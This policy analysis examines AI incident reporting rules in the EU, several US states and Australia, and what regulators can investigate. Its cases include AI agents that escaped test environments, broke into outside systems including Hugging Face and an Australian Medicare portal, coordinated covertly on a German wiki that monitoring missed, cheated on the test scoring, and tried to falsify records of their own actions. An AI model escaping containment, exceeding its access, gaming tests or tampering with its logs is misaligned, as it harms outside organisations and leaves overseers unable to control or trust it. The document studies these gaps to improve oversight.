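Küsters seems right about an unreleased model acting alone, but Sol's involvement gives the Commission a reasonable case here. OpenAI told the AI Office about the event, but that does not settle whether it had to, because a company can disclose an event voluntarily.

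Küsters wants the Commission to clarify the rules through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a dedicated reporting mechanism. The first two options have the same weakness as the Code's cybersecurity category, because guidance cannot remove the exemption if the Act exempts internal tests. A voluntary channel would avoid this legal problem but depend on companies choosing to report. Lagodinsky thinks lawmakers would have to update the Act if the broad reading of the exemption is correct. Küsters points out that independent accident investigators in aviation cover test flights as well as certified ones. The comparison is apt because developers run their riskiest capability tests before release.

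Even without the exemption, the EU's focus on harm would have delayed any report. The Next Web writes that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their test environment. Hugging Face announced the breach about seven weeks later. In May, nobody outside the company had suffered any known harm, so OpenAI would have had nothing to report under the Act's definition, even though a warning would have been most useful then.

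### The German wiki

The takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents raises the question of what counts as harm. The agents used the wiki for two months in the spring of 2026 to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. They wrote about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this after existing monitoring had missed it. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm.

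Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation the company's incident report on the wiki was meant to satisfy.

The wiki incident is hard to fit into any category of serious harm. Nobody died or fell ill, and a dormant wiki is not critical infrastructure. Property damage comes closest, because 18,000 machine-written posts could make a small wiki useless for its original purpose. But hardly anyone was using the wiki, and an administrator could presumably delete the posts. The Code's cybersecurity category would apply only if the agents had broken in. If the wiki let anyone edit its pages, they may only have spammed it. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has addressed whether the models involved were on the market.

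How much the wiki episode revealed is a reason to change the definition of a serious incident, but it does not show that the present definition covers the episode. Agents coordinated with one another for two months on a website that their developer did not control, and the developer's monitoring failed to detect the coordination. A regulator would learn more from that than from many incidents that cause a minor injury.

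The table compares the two cases under the Act, the Code and the voluntary American guidance on AI agents.

| Test | Hugging Face breach | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| One of the Act's four harms | Doubtful | Very doubtful |
| Serious cybersecurity breach (Code of Practice) | Yes | Only if the agents broke in |
| Model on the EU market | Perhaps GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | Not public |
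| Control incident (US guidance) | Yes | Almost certainly |

Both events are easy to classify under the American guidance because it does not require harm. But companies can ignore that guidance, whereas the Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act.

OpenAI may have filed the wiki report as a precaution. If so, the case shows that a company can report an event without first determining whether it legally counts as a serious incident.

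### The Commission's response

The AI Office has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. MLex reports that by early September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies worldwide and was working on the incidents with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Commenting on the wiki report, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take, which suggests that officials read the report closely.

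OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. They include a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiry as the first test of the Act's enforcement.

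On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

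The investigations may not settle what counts as a serious incident. Bloomberg's sources said the events could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would breach the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission could then fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales without deciding whether the company should have reported anything.

It could not avoid the research exemption so easily. Article 2(8) excludes exempt testing from the whole Act, including the duty to assess risk, so both companies would have the same defence as in a case about reporting. If the Commission imposed a fine and the company appealed, the EU's Court of Justice would have to decide what the exemption covers.

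## Who must report, by when, and what goes unreported

Even when an event clearly counts as reportable, somebody has to notice it, realise the duty is theirs and tell the right authority. The developer, the organisation using the system, the victim or a member of the public who sees something odd could all do this, but AI laws place almost all of the duty on developers and providers.

In California, New York and Illinois, only frontier developers have to report. California's SB 53 also requires the state's emergency office to accept voluntary reports from the public. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority. The deployer takes over the provider's full reporting duty only if it can't reach the provider. This rule for deployers has been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest.

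Victims have no duty to report under these laws, though other laws may require it. In the EU, an organisation that suffers a personal data breach usually has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority. A company hacked by an AI agent could therefore face a shorter deadline than the agent's developer.

Developers are good candidates for the main reporting duty because they hold the records and can fix a fault for every customer at once. But they can report only the harms they learn about, and in the housing case the software company would be the last to hear.

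### Small developers, open models and agents

Suppose a ten-person firm downloads an open model (one whose weights anyone can copy) and uses it to build an agent to manage medicine deliveries. The agent ignores its instructions and sends several patients the wrong drugs. The three state laws require nothing of the firm, because it did not train the model and so is not a frontier developer. The company that trained the model may be a frontier developer, but it doesn't see the deliveries or the logs because the agent runs on the firm's computers.

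Matias and Zhang (2026) describe this gap in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's law written for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab. They argue that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for agents, because an agent's danger depends on how independently it acts, where people use it and which tools it can control. They also want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain, since developers of open models often cannot observe incidents themselves.

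Their evidence mostly concerns how widespread agents have become. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of those downloaded were designed to work in unconstrained environments. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that openly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Such an attack would not require any frontier developer's involvement.

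The threshold will also cover less over time if training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched next year by one trained with about 3.3 × 10^25. The developer of the second model would have no duty in any of the three states.

The EU's rules on high-risk systems avoid part of this problem because they depend on how a system is used, whatever the size of the company or model. A two-person firm that sells CV-sorting software will have the same duty to report as a large one. However, an agent used for something outside the Act's list of sensitive uses is not high-risk, even if it can spend money or control equipment.

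A computing threshold is easy to check and spares small companies. Autonomy is much harder to measure, so a law based on it might leave companies to decide whether it covers them, which is what went wrong with New York City's hiring law. Requiring reports from every maker of an agent tool could also overwhelm a small authority. A narrower extension seems workable, in which whoever operates an agent would have to report if the agent injured an outsider or took an unauthorised action on an outsider's system. Matias and Zhang also want to make reporting cheaper, which would matter most to firms without a legal department.

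### The deadlines

Fischer and Presta summarise the American reporting deadlines. The European deadlines come from Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, and from the Code of Practice, which covers the most capable general-purpose models.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Time limit | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
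| California SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developer to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours | Discovery of that risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer to the state's new AI office | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, according to the governor's office in December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer to the emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Probably discovery, as in California |
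| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, usually to the national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the incident by the provider or, where applicable, the deployer |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer that has signed the Code to the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness that its model was involved |

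Article 73 sets outer limits, but a provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Signatories to the Code must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. A developer that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline, because Article 55 of the Act only requires it to report "without undue delay".

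When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. A developer might receive an automated alert on Monday, have an engineer read it on Thursday, and get a lawyer's opinion a month later that the incident is reportable. A 72-hour limit that starts with the lawyer's opinion would end well after a 15-day limit that started on that Thursday. The 72-hour limit ends later whenever the company takes more than 12 days after discovering an incident to decide that it is reportable.

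### One incident under every rule

Suppose that in 2028 a small European company sells an agent that ranks emergency calls for ambulance services. It built the agent on a frontier developer's model. On 1 March the agent overrides its instructions and changes how it ranks calls. An ambulance arrives late, and a man who has had a stroke is left with lasting injuries.

On 20 March, while reviewing a complaint, the ambulance service works out what happened and tells the software company the same day. The software company investigates for two weeks and tells the frontier developer on 3 April. On 24 April the developer concludes that it had lost control of the model and that this caused the injury. In this example, every rule applies and the developer has signed the Code.

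| Rule | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 (software company) | 20 March | 4 April |
| Illinois SB 315 | 3 April | 6 April |
| California SB 53 | 3 April | 18 April |
| Code of Practice | 3 April | 18 April |
| New York RAISE Act | 24 April | 27 April |

New York would receive its report three weeks after Illinois, though both states allow 72 hours. The New York date depends on the word "determining". If New York's 72 hours began when the developer first had good reason to suspect an incident, its report would also be due on about 6 April.

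If the man had died on 1 March, the European deadlines would move to 30 March and 13 April, while the American ones would stay the same. If the developer realised on 3 April that other cities were still using the faulty agent, California's 24-hour rule might require it to warn an authority by 4 April. That report would be the most useful because it could prevent a second injury.

All these dates depend on the ambulance service noticing the error on 20 March. If it had noticed in September instead, every deadline would have fallen about six months later and everyone could still have complied. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale.

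### Philadelphia, Medicare and Gemini

Three delays are easy to confuse: the time a developer takes to detect an incident, to notify an authority, and to tell the victim. Hoefer likewise counts at least three separate periods of time in the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

An Anthropic model sent that tip, about an unsolved murder, through a police website. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) dates it to 18 July, citing the local station 6abc. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic therefore took 81 days to notify the police, including roughly ten weeks before it detected the tip. The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources, but the police criticised the delay.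 A false tip about a living suspect could have done much more damage in ten weeks.

The dates in the Australian case are more exact because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review. The company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September. It said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information.

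So detection took up to 54 days, and telling the victim took at least another 29. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email.

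The government was responsible for those nine days of delay. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. But it also found that the government's procedures, which worked well for malicious attacks, were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident. Officials were unsure whether this one was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. A reporting law needs to provide staff to receive reports as well as set a deadline for making them.

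In the Gemini case, the known delay was in telling the public. Fischer and Presta recount that Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The three companies may have found out earlier.

None of the deadlines in the table is for telling the victim, perhaps because legislators assumed that the authority would do so or that victims would already know. But Philadelphia's police had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written the tip, and only the victim can check its own systems for damage. A short, separate deadline for developers to contact anyone whose systems their models had entered would fill this gap.

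### OpenAI's apology and Australia's plan

OpenAI apologised in late September. It had delayed telling Australia because it wanted to finish investigating and give a full account, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The wish for a complete report is understandable, but Australia could have begun protecting itself knowing only that somebody had got in, and how.

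OpenAI's agents had also accessed systems of the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health without authorisation. OpenAI judged that a fourth incident, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, did not meet its criterion for disclosure because the activity seemed consistent with public access. Yet Information Age reports that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data there before turning to the Medicare portal. That failed attempt would be a near miss by most definitions, and it best explains the agent's behaviour.

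In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI promised to help the country develop ways for developers and governments to identify and disclose such behaviour. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that changes would include immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. These promises go further than the misalignment reporting standard OpenAI had published on 16 September, but the company would still decide what to report.

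On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator and mandatory standards for frontier AI companies operating in Australia, including rapid notification of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that includes misaligned behaviour. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, and by early December it had not said how many days companies would have to report an incident.

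If the reporting period had started on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August under a 72-hour deadline, 26 days sooner than it did, and by 27 August under a 15-day deadline, 14 days sooner. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

Another proposal in the review might help with that. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the review asks officials to explore a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by their models. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Companies could not escape such an offence just by failing to monitor their models, so they would have a reason to detect incidents early, though they might also have a reason to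 say as little as possible about any they found.

Australia's proposed rules cover frontier companies, so they would leave out small developers, as the American laws do. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed rules.

### Why developers and victims miss incidents

A victim often can't tell who attacked it. Cameron's *The five-day gap* describes how Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the July intrusion and used AI to reconstruct what had happened. The company suspected a frontier developer because the attack was sophisticated, but it could not identify the model until OpenAI came forward.

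A victim's obligations can depend on who attacked it. Insurers, customers and the police may need to know whether the intruder was a criminal, a foreign state or a laboratory running a test. Cameron points out that a victim may have to notify an authority before it can find out who the attacker was. Its report might then describe an ordinary cyberattack, and nobody would count it as an AI incident.

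GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Agents could, for example, carry an identifier that outside systems can read, so that a victim knows whom to contact. This would help when a well-behaved agent makes a mistake, such as filing a form on the wrong website. It would be less reliable for an agent that had escaped its controls, because the agent might drop the identifier, and useless for an open model whose user had removed the identifier.

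Developers can overlook an incident among a large number of test runs. Anthropic had to search about 141,000 of its test runs to find the three intrusions into outsiders' systems that it disclosed on 30 July. According to *AI Briefing* (2026), a monthly summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, a setup error had given the models live internet access, although their instructions described a closed simulation.

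If each of the three cases had occupied a single run, the rate would have been about one in 47,000 runs. A spot check of 1,000 randomly chosen runs would then have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them.

OpenAI found the Australian breaches in much the same way, by reviewing what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Both reviews began only after the breach at Hugging Face became public. One victim's good monitoring thus led two developers to discover intrusions at several other organisations, none of which had publicly identified an AI agent as the intruder. Outside researchers also found the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Nobody knows how many other cases remain undiscovered.

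These searches were possible only because the companies had kept their logs. The AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, only in August, so a company that deleted its logs after six months might have lost the evidence. SB 53 has no equivalent rule. GovAI wants the law to specify what data frontier developers must preserve, and the voluntary federal guidance on AI agents recommends that companies keep tamper-resistant logs.

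Logs of an agent's actions are better evidence than the agent's own account of them. Matias and Zhang argue that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for their results, have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. An investigator who asked such a model what had gone wrong might get a plausible but false answer.

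### How much goes unreported in medicine

Nobody has measured what share of AI incidents goes unreported. Medicine has better data, because researchers can search patient records for harm and then check whether anyone reported it. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's 2006 review, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, gathered 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects researchers found through intensive data collection with those reported to an official system.

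In the median study, 94% of the side effects were not reported to the authorities. In half of the studies, the figure was between 82% and 98%. For serious reactions, the median was lower in some general practices, at 80%, but still 95% in hospital studies.

The comparison with AI is loose. Many of the reports depended on busy doctors who had little to gain from filing them, whereas a frontier developer has lawyers and faces fines. But a doctor is usually reporting a fault in somebody else's product, which is less embarrassing than reporting one's own. In AI too, a low count of reports is poor evidence of safety, even for serious harm.

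American law requires manufacturers of AI medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues found 943 such reports between 2010 and 2023 for a group of more than 800 devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, and most of the others had none.

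Many of those devices analyse medical images, and a missed tumour looks to a doctor like an ordinary diagnostic error. A broken glucose monitor is much easier to recognise as a faulty product. Most of the devices may be harmless or rarely used, but the database doesn't show which are safe and which make errors that nobody notices, partly because it does not record how often doctors use each one.

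The reports that do arrive may not contain enough information to tell whether AI contributed to the problem. For *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated With FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024), Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports on devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 (25%) and could not tell in another 148 (34%). A form designed for physical devices has no obvious place to record which version of the software was running or what data it had received.

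AI regulators could estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing two independent sources. For example, if a company's monitoring finds 40 incidents in a year, outside researchers find 10, and 4 appear on both lists, the company caught 40% of the incidents the researchers found. If it caught the same share of all incidents, there were about 100 in total, and about 54 are on neither list. Ecologists use this method to count animals. The estimate will be too low if both sources tend to find the same conspicuous cases, which seems likely for AI incidents, but it would still be useful as a rough minimum.

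### A report that left out the key fact

A company can report on time and still mislead the authority. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, trapped underneath.

Under the federal crash-reporting order, Cruise had a day to report. The report it filed on 3 October described the collision but left out the dragging, as did the follow-up report it filed ten days after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise's leaders had planned to show officials the full video and rely on it instead of explaining the dragging themselves,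 but internet problems interrupted the playback at some of the meetings, and nobody from the company described what the officials had missed.

The omitted fact was the one that mattered most for safety. The car pulled over with a person underneath it because of a fault in Cruise's software, and every car in the fleet could have done the same. The initial collision mattered less, because many drivers might also have failed to avoid a person thrown in front of them. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars. It paid the road safety regulator a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine.

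California's motor vehicle department learned about the dragging from another agency. Ten days after its first meeting with Cruise, it obtained the complete video and could check the company's account against it. An AI developer could omit something just as important from the brief report that SB 53 requires, and the state would have no comparable record to check unless it asked for the developer's logs.

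## Who reviews assessments and investigates incidents

After the Cruise crash, California's motor vehicle department received the company's account, obtained the part of the video it had not seen, checked the account against the video, and on 24 October 2023 suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. People call all four of these steps "review", so an authority's legal duty to review AI reports could mean conducting a full inquiry or only opening the file.

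Suppose the provider of the housing software reports that it wrongly suspended 300 families and has fixed the fault. An authority can:

1. receive the report
2. check that it is complete, and ask for any missing dates
3. test whether it is true, for example by taking a sample of suspended claims and working out how many were correct
4. order a change, such as an end to automatic suspensions

An authority needs only a web form to receive a report and a careful clerk to check that it is complete. To test whether the report is accurate, the authority needs both access to the provider's records and staff who can interpret them. If a sample of those records pointed to 900 wrongful suspensions instead of the 300 reported, the authority would also need the legal power to make the provider act.

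### What each authority can do

| Body | Receives reports and checks that they are complete | Tests whether they are true | Orders a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes | No, but the attorney general can subpoena records | No, but the attorney general can seek a fine |
| New York's DIGIT office | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Unclear; depends partly on the rules it writes | No, but the attorney general can seek a fine |
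| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU national market surveillance authorities | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply | Yes | Yes |
| White House task force | Not yet in an organised way | No | No |

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to review incident reports but gives it no power to inspect a developer's logs. Cal OES explains on its portal page what to file, but not what its staff do with a filing. The portal belongs to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose staff presumably know computer intrusions well, but judging whether a model deceived its developer takes a different skill.

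The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, describes government bodies as empowered under SB 53 to verify companies' claims. This overstates their power, because the statute leaves most verification to an attorney general who must first decide that a case is worth pursuing. The report's list of contributors also shows how hard it will be for the state to hire. One of its writers has since joined Cal OES, but another has gone to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

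New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust opened its portal on 10 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident occurred or learns facts that establish a reasonable belief that one did. A developer therefore can't extend the deadline by waiting for its lawyers' final opinion. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including for false statements. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

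DIGIT can write rules, so it may be able to require more detailed reports than the statute does. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which examines banks and insurers, so its colleagues know how to question a regulated company, but it still has to find people who understand frontier models.

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers over frontier developers. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. In its first four months with these powers, its only known use of them was to request information from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but their work includes promoting European AI as well as supervising it.

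National market surveillance authorities can also both receive incident reports and order recalls. Article 73 gives them seven days after a report to take appropriate measures. They can examine training data and, as a last resort, source code. But these powers will do little for the housing claimants if the inspector's experience is in products like lifts and toys and there is no one to consult about scoring software.

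The White House's Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority or budget, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Emil Michael, the defence official in charge of incidents, is still building the system companies will use to report them. Stan reports that the task force's leaders have warned they will not tolerate late notice or "inadequate corrective action", but the task force cannot inspect a company to check whether a correction was adequate. It has commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three topics (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

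The task force's leaders do have powers in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson, for example, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their test environments. Companies deciding how candid to be with the task force will know that Ferguson's agency is already investigating the industry. Investigating METR could also make other outside researchers wary of looking into incidents.

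Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead when an incident threatens national security, because states often lack the money and expertise. But for now, the federal task force has less legal power over reports than the states do.

### What an investigator has to find out

In July, Arnold and Llerena collected the questions the Hugging Face breach left open. Some, which they credit to the researcher Stephen Casper, are about how alarming the breach was. One is how hard the test environment was to escape. Others are about OpenAI's preparedness, such as how it detected the breach, whether anything similar had happened before, and how quickly it told the people affected. The rest are about what happens next, including when OpenAI will restart testing and with what safeguards.

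The table compares these questions with what a developer must put in a report.

| Question | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | Yes, briefly | Yes, including the chain of events |
| What instructions and incentives did the model have? | No | Partly, in an analysis of the root cause |
| How hard were the safeguards to escape? | No | Partly, if a safeguard failed |
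| Had anything similar happened before? | No | Yes, if the developer's monitoring found a related pattern |
| How long did it take to detect the incident and tell the victim? | No | Partly |
| What will the developer change? | No | Yes |

A developer could answer only the first question and still comply fully with SB 53. The Code covers much more, but the company that had the incident supplies the answers, and no outsider has to check them.

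Longer forms would help only up to a point. Nobody designing a form in 2025 would have thought to ask whether hundreds of agents, each working on its own test, had been messaging one another. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers because officials often won't know which details they need until after a serious event.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July, eight days after it disclosed its part in the breach. No regulator had ordered one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, sets out the terms. OpenAI chose the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

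Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They interviewed nine researchers and examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

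For the first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps in its draft reports, and OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, which led METR to expand and revise its findings significantly. If OpenAI had stopped at the two days it first offered, the public would have received a less reliable account that was still labeled independent.

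METR found that about 1,200 agents were communicating, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together to find ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scoring worked, whereas earlier accounts had said they wanted the answers.

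The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. They succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case METR found was a small trial. California's reporting threshold depends partly on whether a model deceived its developer, and METR's evidence makes deception much easier to argue than it was in July. OpenAI's lawyers could still reply that the agents wanted to fool a scoring check that did not exist, and that deception alone does not demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. But the duty to report may depend on a fact that came out only because OpenAI let investigators in.

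The findings also matter for EU law. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. That weakens the argument that a model on the European market contributed to the breach, although even a few Sol agents could have made a difference.

Many of Arnold and Llerena's questions remained open. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. METR also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards from May and kept compromising its own systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the agreed dates.

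There was also too much evidence for three people to read in six days. Each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, and most transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. One person would need about 25 working days to read a transcript of four million tokens, or roughly three million words. METR therefore left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It caught these agents making errors and judging the behaviour they reviewed too charitably, and it could not rule out that they had misled it.

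OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that it lost nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. However, OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the main model and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR also acknowledges that its judgement calls during drafting were affected by knowing that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the access and editorial independence that air accident investigators have.

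The investigation is a reliable source on what the agents did, because METR traced a random sample of their messages and concluded that its transcripts captured slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The investigation provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI behaved responsibly.

### Company, auditor, regulator or board

| Investigator | Independence | Access | Expertise | Speed |
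|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | None | Complete | High | Can start at once |
| An auditor the company pays | Limited, since the company can replace it | Whatever the contract allows | Varies | Fast if already under contract |
| A regulator | High, except on its own mistakes | Whatever the law allows | Hard to recruit | Slow unless staff are in place |
| An independent board | Highest | Nearly complete, with a power to subpoena | Partly borrowed from companies | A year or more for a full report |

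Every investigation has to begin with the company, because only its engineers can stop the agents and save the logs, but it is a problem if the investigation also ends there. Under the reporting standard that OpenAI published in September, the company decides what to disclose (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). OpenAI did bring in outside advisers on the Hugging Face breach, including the security firm CrowdStrike, which it engaged to validate "key findings", according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Such validation is useful for checking what OpenAI found, but less useful for finding what it missed.

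Paid auditors will soon have a larger role. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them.

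The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire an auditor, form the internal team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards for the audit exist. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

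An auditor under the accord assesses whether controls work. That could include studying past incidents, but the accord does not make the auditor an incident investigator. The accord also creates no legal requirement, and Trump said when it was signed that AI companies should police themselves.

An auditor has a conflict of interest when the company it examines pays it. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. No similar body inspects AI auditors. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, but the developer will still hire and pay the auditor. An authority could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer for the audit.

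A regulator doesn't depend on the company for its next contract, but it may struggle to find investigators in time. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) notes that federal hiring typically takes months, when days matter in a crisis. Keeping hundreds of AI specialists on staff at private-sector pay would cost too much, and existing pay ceilings probably rule it out. The paper instead proposes that the government prepare ways to bring in outside experts for short periods. Many of those experts work for AI developers, so the government would need to keep them off investigations of their employers.

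A regulator can also have a stake in the result of an investigation. If the AI Office had accepted a developer's risk assessment shortly before an accident, a finding that the assessment was poor would embarrass the office too.

The United States has a separate investigator for transport accidents largely for this reason. In 1974 Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Transportation Department, which regulates airlines. The board can subpoena records and take custody of wreckage and flight recorders. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. Courts can't admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies risk less by cooperating.

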